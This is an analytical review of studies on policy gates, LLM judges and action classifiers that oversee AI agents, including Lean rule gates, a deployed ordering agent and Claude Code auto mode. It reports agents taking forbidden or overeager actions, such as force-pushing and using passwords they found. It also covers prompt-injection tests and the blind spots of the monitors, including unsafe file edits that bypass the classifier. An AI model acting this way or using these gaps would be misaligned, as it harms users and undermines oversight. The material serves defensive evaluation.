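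The policies for τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks were written as 45 rules in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. A tool call runs only if a rule permits it, it meets every applicable requirement, no ban applies and no check fails with an error. Rules can refer to earlier events, for example to require that the agent has already looked up the booking.

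Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules. The proof doesn't cover whether the rules match the written policy or whether the input facts are true.

Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks once per condition. Without the gate, they executed at least 33 forbidden calls, in 28 of 1,390 runs. The true number may be higher, because replaying a finished run can't establish whether the customer had consented. With the gate, they executed none, which follows from the design.

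| | No gate | Rejection only | Rejection with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, all tasks | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Success, airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Success, retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Success, telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Rejected actions that the agent later completed within the rules | – | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

Agents that received a reason and a hint repeated forbidden calls less often and more often met the missing requirement, for example by asking the customer to confirm. Their success rate was 2 points higher than with a bare rejection, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The evidence that bare rejections lowered the success rate, by 3.8 points, is stronger (p = 0.007).

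Nearly all of the loss was in retail. One retail rule, which is stricter than the written policy, applied to 158 of the blocked calls and may explain part of the loss. The lack of a large gain in the airline tasks is less surprising, because these agents rarely made a forbidden change even without the gate.

Lean can also search for a small change that would make a rejected call acceptable. Of 1,613 rejections, 252 were due to the values of the arguments, and the search found a provably permitted alternative for 88 of these, typically within 2 milliseconds. Most of the alternatives sent a refund to the original payment method. Sankar and colleagues ran the search after the conversations had ended, so they don't know whether the alternatives would have helped the agents. The search can't repair the forbidden cancellation, because no change to the arguments would make the customer eligible.

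A judge, the largest of the five Qwen models, still flagged 182 calls that the gate had allowed. It classified the customer's consent as inadequate in 71 of them, though the gate had a recorded confirmation. Another 37 depended on facts the judge didn't have access to, such as whether a phone line was abroad. The Lean policy had no rule for 69 more, and the remaining 5 only read data. The gate was also sometimes wrong about consent, because a separate model call had produced the confirmation records and some of them were incorrect.

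### Turning a written policy into rules

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates much of the work of writing and maintaining rules like these, but the company behind the system has not released its code.

A program first splits the policy into clauses. A language model, Gemma 4 26B, then matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list and names the tools the rule should guard. It does this five times, and only rules that appear in a majority of the runs are kept. The model does not enforce the rules. People write the list of conditions in advance, along with the code that evaluates each one. For example, the clause on cancellations becomes a rule that rejects calls to cancel_reservation when the booking is ineligible.

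Before the vote, code checks whether each proposed rule can work. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. That included the two lookup tools that authenticate the customer, so no conversation could have got past the first step. Other rules depended on an argument the tool doesn't have, or required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look anything up.

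These checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed airline rules (37%) and 7 of 53 retail rules (13%). After the vote merged duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate trial with all the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. A frontier model made some of the same mistakes, so checks are still needed with a better model.

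A rule can also work as written and still be wrong. In telecom, the model wrote a rule that banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the agent should send one. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

### What the compiled rules caught and missed

Yu and colleagues measured the result against a separate set of hand-written reference rules. With Gemma 4 26B as the agent, the share of database changes that broke a reference rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks. The success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6% in airline and fell from 52.4% to 50.2% in retail, but neither change was statistically significant.

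The 66.3% figure depends partly on how one reads the policy. The reference rules require a separate confirmation for every change. If one "yes" covers all the changes the agent has just announced, the figure without the gate is 36.8%. The Lean replay couldn't check consent, which helps explain why it found so few violations on the same benchmark.

An agent's success rate can also rise sharply even when the agent does very little. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the same airline rules raised success from 22.8% to 46.8%, but the gated agent made only 28 database changes in 250 runs. At least 89 of its 117 successful runs therefore left the database unchanged. An agent whose gate rejected every change would pass those tasks too, so its score would be a useful baseline for experiments like this.

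The compiled rules would have rejected 228 of the 234 airline calls that the reference rules reject, and 153 of 190 in retail. They also rejected some valid calls. The model turned the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks every call to the flight-change tool for these bookings, but the agent also uses that tool to change the cabin, which the policy allows. At least four rejections in a sample of successful runs were wrong for this reason. The comparison with the reference rules could not reveal the mistake because those rules, written by hand, contain it too.

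Some clauses don't fit this format, such as rules about what the agent tells the customer. The reference rules also don't check that the agent listed the details of a change before asking for a "yes", because Yu and colleagues found no way to do this in code.

The model also missed clauses that code could have checked. It extracted rules from only 6 of 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of 12 sections of the retail policy. Two missing retail clauses, on where a refund may go and on exchanging an item for itself, account for 21 of the 40 violations that got past the gate. The reference rules don't test whether insurance covers the customer's reason for cancelling, so a cancellation that was wrong on that ground would not count as a violation.

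Yu and colleagues also tried a model that read the whole dialogue before every database change. Its success rate did not differ significantly from the gate's, but the simulations took 74% longer.

### When rules block legitimate work

Both groups also tested attacks that use hidden or malicious instructions to misuse the agent. In most of these tests, Sankar and colleagues gave agents read-only access to data. The success rate of direct attacks then fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks required changing data.

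Yu and colleagues blocked actions on people, channels or links that the user hadn't named. In a simulated Slack workspace, this cut the success rate of attacks from 70.5% to zero, but it also cut success on legitimate tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%. Slack users often ask the agent to act on something it has to read to find, such as a link that a colleague posted, and the rule can't distinguish this from an attack. In banking, where users mostly name the recipient or pay someone they have paid before, success on legitimate tasks fell only from 79.2% to 70.8%.

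### Checking the order of steps

An agent can make all the right calls in the wrong order. In *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), code checks whole traces against rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen before or after something else. One such rule is that every search must eventually be followed by a citation. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

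C = 1 − (weight of broken rules) / (weight of all rules).

The same rules can block calls during a run, except for those, like the citation rule, that the agent could still satisfy later.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve artificial workflows with simple arithmetic tools. The models were much better at choosing tools than at using them in the required order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct final answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall sequence. Ordering errors may be harmless in an arithmetic exercise, but they would be serious if the rule were to get confirmation before cancelling. The rules also come from a single reference trace, so they penalise other valid orders.

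In one setting, the gate blocked rule-breaking calls and warned the agent, but let a call through if the agent repeated it exactly. Compliance rose for five of the seven models, with the largest gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 0.60 to 0.87. A stricter setting ended the run after three violations of the same rule, which left the agent no chance to recover. It gave the lowest compliance of any setting for three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the highest for one.

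### Agreement of 77.6% and a kappa of 0.09

Elkoussy and Perez also compared a code check with a judge on three models' answers to questions about where to find functions and classes in Python projects. The code check passed an answer if every file path, identifier and number in it appeared in a tool result. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the trace and decided whether it supported every factual claim in the answer.

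The judge and the code check agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but kappa was only 0.09. Because the judge rated 6.4% of the answers as supported and the code check passed 20.9%, chance alone would produce agreement on 75.4% of traces.

| | Code check passes | Code check fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: supported** | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| **Judge: not supported** | 18.4% | 75.2% |

In the table, more than half of the answers that the judge considered supported had failed the code check. This contradicts Elkoussy and Perez's interpretation that the judge treats passing the check as necessary but not sufficient. If they were right, the judge would have considered none of the failed answers supported, agreement would be 85.5% and kappa would be 0.41.

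The kappa is too low for a team to substitute one grader for the other. It doesn't show which grader is wrong, because no people labeled the answers. The graders also test different things. The code check automatically passes a refusal that names no files, and it also passes a false claim about a file the agent opened. To learn more, a team would have reviewers label a sample from each of the two cells where the graders disagree.

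Yu and colleagues did a similar audit after an equally poor result. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with their reference rules on 51.6% of 159 database changes, with a kappa of 0.02. They compared the 77 disagreements with the recorded facts and found 30 errors by the judge and 3 by the rules. Another 43 came from different readings of the confirmation clause, and one remained unresolved. A kappa near zero can thus result largely from one ambiguous sentence in the policy. The three rule errors led Yu and colleagues to add two rules, which raised the measured violation rate of the gated retail agent from 3.3% to 6.9%.

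### Do gates only help weak models and badly built tools?

Reddy and colleagues ran two controls that partly support the objection that gates only make up for careless tools. The retail tools in τ²-bench already reject many forbidden calls, such as cancelling an order that is no longer pending. Adding gates to eight retail tasks changed the number of successful runs from 40 of 64 to 37, a difference well within chance. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where bad calls usually return an error, a gate that checked calls against the tool definitions never fired in 200 tasks.

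If the airline can edit cancel_reservation, it should put the eligibility check there, as Reddy and colleagues recommend. The check is still deterministic and still runs before the action. A separate gate makes sense when another company owns the tool or when a rule depends on the conversation. In retail, the rules that Yu and colleagues compiled rejected 208 calls, 84% of them because the customer hadn't confirmed. Those rejections prevented violations but didn't raise the success rate.

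There is less evidence on stronger models. The gates fired in 43 of gpt-5.2's 250 runs, so that model still proposed forbidden changes. Without a gate, the smallest Qwen model carried out a forbidden change in 10 of 278 runs and the largest in 3. Enforcing the order of steps with a warning slightly lowered compliance for the two models that had scored highest without it. In the airline tasks, the Lean gate with reasons lowered the smallest model's success by 6 percentage points and raised the largest model's by 4. This is the opposite of what the sceptic would predict, but the changes amount to only three tasks and two tasks.

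A better model can also lower a gate's precision, because forbidden calls become rarer. Suppose a gate catches every forbidden cancellation but wrongly rejects 2% of legitimate ones. If a new model cuts the forbidden share of proposed cancellations from 30% to 1%, the share of rejections that are wrong rises from about 4% to about two thirds. Teams should recheck each gate's precision when they upgrade the agent, even if the gate itself hasn't changed.

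## A case report: the judge on an ordering agent

The experiments with gates used benchmarks, whereas *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports on a deployed agent that already had a gate, a judge and a release check. Zhang, Wang and Lei's company, Lumivate, built the agent to take food and drink orders, and the version they studied serves a coffee brand in Singapore whose customers write in English and Mandarin. The agent searches the menu, changes the cart, answers questions about products and applies dietary restrictions. The gate is meant to stop it from placing an order until the customer has explicitly confirmed.

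The customers in the study were simulated. For each conversation, which Zhang and colleagues call a round, a program picked a scenario, such as a large group order or a cancellation, and played a customer who sent five to nine messages. The program favoured scenarios in which the agent has to keep track of earlier messages. Zhang and colleagues think the automatic checks are worst at these, so they expect the checks to catch relatively more on real traffic.

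After each round, a judge scored the agent pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalization. It explained each score and could add a note about a suspected bug. Failures went into a ledger, and cases that recurred became regression tests. A separate release check failed a round only if the agent crashed, returned no response or broke a hard-coded rule about a single turn.

Human review was the standard for both. An analyst read the messages and tool calls and recorded a pattern only if the same problem recurred across rounds, scenarios or languages.

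### Two of nine, then none of 23

| Rounds | What the reviewers found | What the automatic checks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 166–196 | 9 recurring patterns | 2 patterns |
| 166–265 | 23 defects and 7 further patterns | None of the 23 defects |
| 1–160 of a new set, after fixes | 85 confirmed issues and 14 further patterns | No count given |

The "one in five" in the title comes from the 22% in the first batch and a running estimate of about 18% across batches. Zhang and colleagues give no counts for the running estimate. The first batch had only nine patterns, so the 95% interval around the 22% runs from 6% to 55%. The batches can't be pooled into one recall figure because they use different units (patterns, defects and rounds).

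The first two batches also overlap. Zhang and colleagues credit the release check with catching two patterns in rounds 166–196, but they report that it failed none of the rounds from 166 to 265, so the two patterns probably came from the ledger, which contains the judge's failed scores. Zhang and colleagues also describe the 23 defects as "in the ledger". If they mean the same ledger, the judge had marked down some of the defects that the headline counts as missed.

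A single analyst confirmed the 23 defects. In the third batch, a second reviewer tried to refute each of 147 suspected issues and upheld 85. Zhang and colleagues call that review "human-in-the-loop" and say they "prompted" the second reviewer, so language models may have done part of it. A companion paper, *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), cites the result of 0 out of 23 only as motivation.

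### The notes the release check ignored

Zhang and colleagues then looked at everything the judge had written in 220 rounds. The release check had passed all 220, but the judge had written a bug note on 125. A script sorted the notes by keyword.

| What the note describes | Notes | Filed under brand voice |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of the order | 105 | 104 |
| Contents of the cart | 9 | 9 |
| Tone | 1 | 1 |
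| Product knowledge or tools | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 8 | 5 |
| **Total** | **125** | **121** |

Of the 114 notes about confirmation or the cart, 113 were under brand voice. None of the notes affected the release check, because its code doesn't use the judge's scores. An earlier set of 381 rounds had the same problem. The release check failed 121 of those rounds, always because the agent returned no response. It passed all 144 rounds in which the agent responded and the judge wrote a note.

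The 0 out of 23 is therefore the recall of a check that looks for crashes and applies a few fixed rules, so it is not evidence that the judge failed to notice the defects. The confidence interval that Zhang and colleagues put around it, from 0% to 14%, is not relevant either, because the check could not respond to a low quality score, however many rounds were run.

Nobody checked all 125 notes, so it is less clear how many were right. Two annotators independently read 80 rounds without seeing the judge's output. One found a defect in 15 rounds and the other in 9, with 8 rounds in common. If they missed defects independently, about 17 of the 80 rounds (15 × 9 / 8), or 21%, were defective. The judge wrote notes on 57% of the rounds it reviewed. If those rounds were similar to the annotators' 80, more than half of the notes were false alarms.

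However, *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* describes a bug that could explain the notes about confirmation. The agent had sometimes placed orders without confirmation, and a batch of fixes made the confirmation gate too strict. For a time, an explicit "confirm" produced no order in roughly half of the rounds. If the 220 rounds date from that period, the 105 notes about confirmation, on 48% of rounds, could be accurate reports of this bug. The 80 annotated rounds would then have to come mostly from another period.

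Zhang and colleagues write that the judge makes the right observation on a majority of defective rounds. Their data show only that it wrote a note on a majority of all rounds. Having people read the 125 notes would quickly show how good the notes are.

### Three failures in one number

The headline combines three failures that need different fixes: the judge may fail to detect a defect, it may have no category for the defect, or its verdict may not lead to any action.

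The study has little evidence on how often the judge missed defects. Zhang and colleagues rate its ability to catch seven kinds of defect, from "medium" for invented statistics and replies in the wrong language to almost none for problems that span the whole conversation, but they give no counts to support these ratings. They rate its ability to catch confirmation failures as "very low", although it wrote 105 notes about confirmation, so the ratings can't simply reflect what it flagged.

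The judge's missing categories are easier to establish. Of the 30 patterns reviewers found across the batches, 15 concern the state of the conversation, guardrails, recovery from problems or safety, and the judge had no axis for any of these. It could describe such problems in the free-text field but couldn't score them properly. A developer who sorted the failures by axis would see a problem with the agent's tone and might rewrite its style instructions without fixing the fault that kept customers from placing orders.

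Zhang and colleagues confirmed in the code that the connection was missing. Without it, even a perfect judge with a complete rubric would not have failed any round. But if the team had connected the judge as it stood, a release check that failed every round with a bug note would have failed 125 of the 220 rounds, and the team would have had to read all 125 to find out which failures were real.

### An allergy declared after the order

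In one scenario, the customer asks what is in the cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to "go ahead and confirm anyway". Suppose the cart contains a latte. The agent added it earlier at the customer's request, which was correct at the time, and then listed the cart accurately. After the customer's last message, the agent places the order and politely says so. The confirmation gate allows this because the customer confirmed.

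The judge can detect the defect only by comparing the cart with the customer's later message about the allergy. The last exchange shows that the customer has an allergy and that the agent followed instructions, but not whether the order contains dairy. If the cart held only black coffee, the same reply would be fine. The turn in which the agent added the latte also looks fine on its own, because the customer hadn't mentioned an allergy yet.

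Zhang and colleagues say the agent should have checked the cart against the allergy before placing the order. It could have pointed out the latte and asked again. The word "anyway" is somewhat ambiguous, since the customer might be buying the latte for someone else, so a rubric should specify whether a second confirmation is enough. The judge classified this scenario under brand voice.

It isn't clear whether the judge missed the cart or wasn't given it. Zhang and colleagues say in one place that the judge scored the transcript and in another that it scored the final response. The judge's many notes about confirmation suggest it was given more than the final response, because that response alone rarely shows whether the customer had agreed to the order.

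Defects of this kind also occur with real customers. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service conversation in which the customer said the agent had the wrong order. The agent kept using the old order and showed that order's details again, and the customer confirmed them. The conversation ended with a transfer to a person, and the agent never checked the order the customer meant. Someone who hadn't read the customer's correction might find every later message reasonable.

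### Why zero flags can't be corrected

A team cannot estimate the true defect rate from the release check by correcting for its errors, because a check that ignores quality reports 0% whether one round in a hundred is defective or ninety are. The Rogan-Gladen formula fails in this case, and prediction-powered inference just returns the defect rate in the human-labelled sample.

A near-zero flag rate is evidence of a low defect rate once the team has used human labels to establish the judge's recall, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in calling any such rate uninformative. For example, if a judge is known to have 60% recall and flags none of 100 randomly chosen rounds, the defect rate is probably below 5%.

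Zhang and colleagues also illustrate how much a check with low recall could undercount defects. If the check flags 10% of rounds, they calculate a true defect rate of 29–56%. The calculation assumes a specificity of at least 95% and uses the recall of about 0.2 from the batches, which counts patterns instead of rounds. If specificity were 90%, false alarms alone would account for the 10%, and the formula would give a defect rate of zero. They acknowledge that they haven't measured specificity and present the range only as an illustration.

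### Two untested repairs

Zhang and colleagues propose two repairs but have tested neither. The first is to show the judge how the state changes over the conversation, including the cart before and after each turn, the order awaiting confirmation and any declared allergies. The second is to add axes for state-tracking, guardrails, recovery and safety, and to let a failure on any of them fail the release check. They predict that the new axes alone would fix the labels but catch few additional defects that span several turns. They suggest testing this by running the revised judge on a human-labelled batch.

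Another study provides some evidence on the first repair. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what judges saw when they checked texts such as summaries and answers. On one benchmark, showing three judges the source material raised their balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, from 0.57–0.59 to 0.78–0.80. The difference between the cheapest and the most expensive judge was much smaller.

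The results for agents are more mixed. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) restored tool calls that were missing from the judges' input. When Claude Opus 5 saw each run only up to the step it was judging, it flagged 2 of 30 faulty steps without the missing calls and 20 with them. With the calls restored, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 19 faulty steps instead of 22, but it also flagged fewer of the 30 comparison steps, 9 instead of 15. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a judge that already had the transcript also received the server's full audit logs. It missed the same 12 of 27 safety violations as before and raised two more false alarms.

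*Claw-Eval* therefore uses code for every criterion that can be written as a rule. This approach suits a shopping cart. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) reconstructs the cart after each change by replaying the successful tool results. If the agent says it has added an item but the log contains no matching call, the code records a "phantom action". In the allergy scenario, similar code could list the dairy products in the cart, but a model would still have to recognise that the customer had declared an allergy.

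The second repair could do harm if the team connects the judge before giving it the right information. Kumar and colleagues had a system revise its answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the task's instructions. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%, whereas telling the system to revise without feedback raised it to 87%. Developers who changed the agent to satisfy such a judge could make it worse in the same way, even though a release check doesn't itself rewrite answers.

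A code test can catch the confirmation bug without a judge, by sending an explicit "confirm" for a valid order and checking that the agent calls create_order. When *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* appeared, Lumivate had 238 code tests but had not yet written this one, though its test software reports the part of the agent that handles confirmation as "uncovered" instead of passed. The existing tests have also not yet been shown to catch real bugs. When Zhang and colleagues restored two old bugs from the agent's history, every test still passed.

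## Models that approve or monitor actions in deployed coding agents

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a model's verdict can determine whether a command runs, whereas nothing acted on the judge's notes at Lumivate. Claude Code edits files and runs shell commands, which can do almost anything the user's account can, from running tests to deleting a database. A team can write a gate for a single tool such as cancel_reservation, but it can't list in advance every shell command that would go beyond what a developer asked for.

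Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each command and file change, and users who tired of this could turn off the checks. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to approve actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the feature as a research preview for the Team plan.

### A model's decision inside fixed rules

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes the checks a proposed action goes through:

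1. Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and actions that match the user's own narrow allow rules. It suspends rules broad enough to run any code, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would hide the riskiest commands from the classifier.
2. Code allows edits to files inside the project folder, on the grounds that the developer can review them with version control.
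3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and work that the agent delegates to other agents. The classifier first gives a one-word answer, and its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
4. If that answer is "block", the model reads the same input again and reasons step by step before it decides. Most actions never get this far.

The classifier's prompt contains more than twenty rules on what to block, a short list of exceptions, and instructions for interpreting the user's intent. The classifier treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

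When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. Code counts the blocks, and after three in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and escalates to the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

When the main agent delegates work to a subagent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any delegated task would look fully authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the instruction before the handover. It also reviews the subagent's actions once the subagent finishes, but by then it can only add a warning to the results.

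### What the classifier is not shown

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Code removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved something. It also removes all tool results, because an attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or file. A separate probe scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

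Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching unauthorised actions. When it saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

However, the classifier can't check facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up. A classifier with the same inputs would probably have allowed the forbidden cancellation of 15 May, because the customer requested and confirmed it, and the true booking date appears only in a tool result.

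Anthropic has since started using code to collect a few facts for the classifier. The classifier now receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and the destination's status (public, private or trusted) before the agent publishes code.

### Misses and false alarms in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real "overeager" actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find.

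| | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage thus cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms and about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had correctly flagged.

If the 17% miss rate is 9 of 52 actions, its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. An employee either refused each of the 52 actions or flagged it afterwards, so the sample includes only actions that people noticed. If the actions people overlook are also harder for the classifier to catch, its true miss rate is higher.

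In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the shared history. The classifier labels the force-push as destructive but treats the user's request as permission for it. In other cases, it treats one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

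The classifier's precision, the share of its blocks that stop overeager actions, depends on how common those actions are, and Anthropic has not published that rate. If one in 1,000 calls that reach the classifier is overeager, then 100,000 calls include 100 overeager ones. The classifier would block 83 of them along with about 400 harmless calls, for a precision of 17%. Precision would be 68% if one call in 100 were overeager, and 2% if one in 10,000 were.

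The wide interval around the miss rate has little effect on precision, which stays between about 15% and 19% if one in 1,000 actions is overeager. But the number of overeager actions that run could range from 9 to 30.

Low precision matters less here than in a queue of alerts that people have to read, because after a false block the agent usually has to retry only once. False blocks alone would also rarely trigger the counter. At a rate of 0.4%, it takes about 5,000 calls on average to reach 20 false blocks, although they may come in clusters.

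The counter offers weaker protection against an agent that keeps trying. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time, but a classifier that blocks one version of an action will probably block a similar one.

### Hard denials and the wider rollout

By August the classifier also had what Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls hard denials, which are categories of action that the classifier is supposed never to approve, even if the user asks. One category covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own categories.

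A hard denial directly addresses the typical miss, in which the classifier misreads consent, because consent no longer matters for these actions. But a model still has to recognise that a command sends data outside, so a hard denial is not a deterministic gate.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic announced on 22 October that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on those plans the following week, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change applied to their accounts. Users can still choose another mode, and Anthropic still recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems by hand.

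### Testers and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic justifies the new default by comparing auto mode with how users handle permission prompts. Users approve 97% of them, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click without reading. The approval rate is weak evidence for that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

A controlled experiment is much better evidence. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier. The published totals fill in this table:

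| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. If a tester had also reviewed everything the classifier allowed, they would have caught only six more. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

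Chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap this large. It is less certain that the 13.6% applies to developers at work, since the testers were in a test environment with no code or data of their own to lose. Developers whose own database is at stake may read more carefully, although the drop over a session would probably affect them too.

The classifier's 89% may also overstate its performance. A planted command that is clearly dangerous has nothing to do with the tester's request, so the classifier doesn't have to decide whether the user consented, which is where it made most of its mistakes in March. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, and a few commands shown many times would be weaker evidence than 1,053 different ones. It also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in these sessions. The March figure of 0.4% suggests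 that the classifier wasn't just blocking everything, but that figure comes from an earlier version and different traffic.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic examined user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

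Users chose their own approval mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic advises manual review for production systems. If cautious users follow this advice, manual sessions involve production systems more often and so have more opportunities for severe harm. Part of the gap would then exist even if both kinds of approval worked equally well.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. Out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, about 6 manual ones and 7 auto mode ones would then contain serious harm. The ranking reverses in this way whenever auto mode sessions are flagged more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic gives neither the flag rates nor the number of sessions, and it reports no comparison of the grading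 model with human reviewers. All of these problems would affect every severity level, so the presence of the gap at every level does not rule them out.

Anthropic also paid for two outside evaluations. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of those that worked. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate across the shared and held-out attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to the held-out attacks, which Anthropic had not seen. Among these, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

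Trajectory Labs tested 72 scenarios in which outside content tries to redirect the agent, running each ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With all approval switched off, an average of 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, which would be about two in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The result is therefore good evidence that the models resist these attacks, but almost no evidence of how much auto mode's classifier helps. Attacks succeeded more often against OpenAI's Codex, a rival coding agent, so a reviewer could make a larger difference. The success rate was 19.0% with full access and 5.8% with an automatic reviewer.

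### Requests with an unclear target

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests about stale jobs, old code branches, stored files and unhealthy services. In each case, a fixed rule determines what the agent may change, and very similar items are off limits. For example, a developer who writes "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" has clearly given permission to cancel a job, but that permission covers job-dev-4812-a and not job-dev-4812-s.

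Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 changes, more than half of them unsafe.

| | Unsafe actions | Missed | Safe actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | 142 | 115 (81%) | 111 | 22 (20%) |
| Changes that reached the classifier | 91 | 64 (70%) | 69 | 22 (32%) |
| File edits that the fixed rules allowed | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

The classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it received and 32% of the safe ones (Youden's J was about zero), so on these requests its blocks gave almost no information about which actions were unsafe. This is partly because 13 of the 22 false blocks came from service restarts, where the agent raised the count by retrying blocked commands one at a time. The main problem seems to be that the classifier never receives tool results, which show who owns each job. Without that information, it can't distinguish the permitted job from the neighbouring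 one.

Another 51 unsafe actions never reached the classifier, so a better classifier would not have prevented them. When the usual command was missing, the agent often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects, and the fixed rules allow any edit inside the project folder. Anthropic argues that developers can review such edits later. That works for source code, but the argument is much weaker for a file that acts as a live database, because the change takes effect at once.

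Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested the April version of auto mode, before Anthropic gave the classifier more context. Claude Opus labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would lower the overall miss rate only to 79.6%.

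The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely without auto mode and 42 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### The same operation with and without permission

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole action fixed and varies only the permission, whereas the test by Ji and colleagues varies the action's target. A refund, for example, may be allowed under an active delegation and forbidden once someone has revoked that delegation. Each of the 50 scenarios has two allowed and two forbidden versions, which three security specialists labelled. A guardrail that decides by how dangerous the action looks will give all four versions the same answer and get two wrong. The study tests the step at which auto mode's classifier usually fails, though it did not include auto mode itself.

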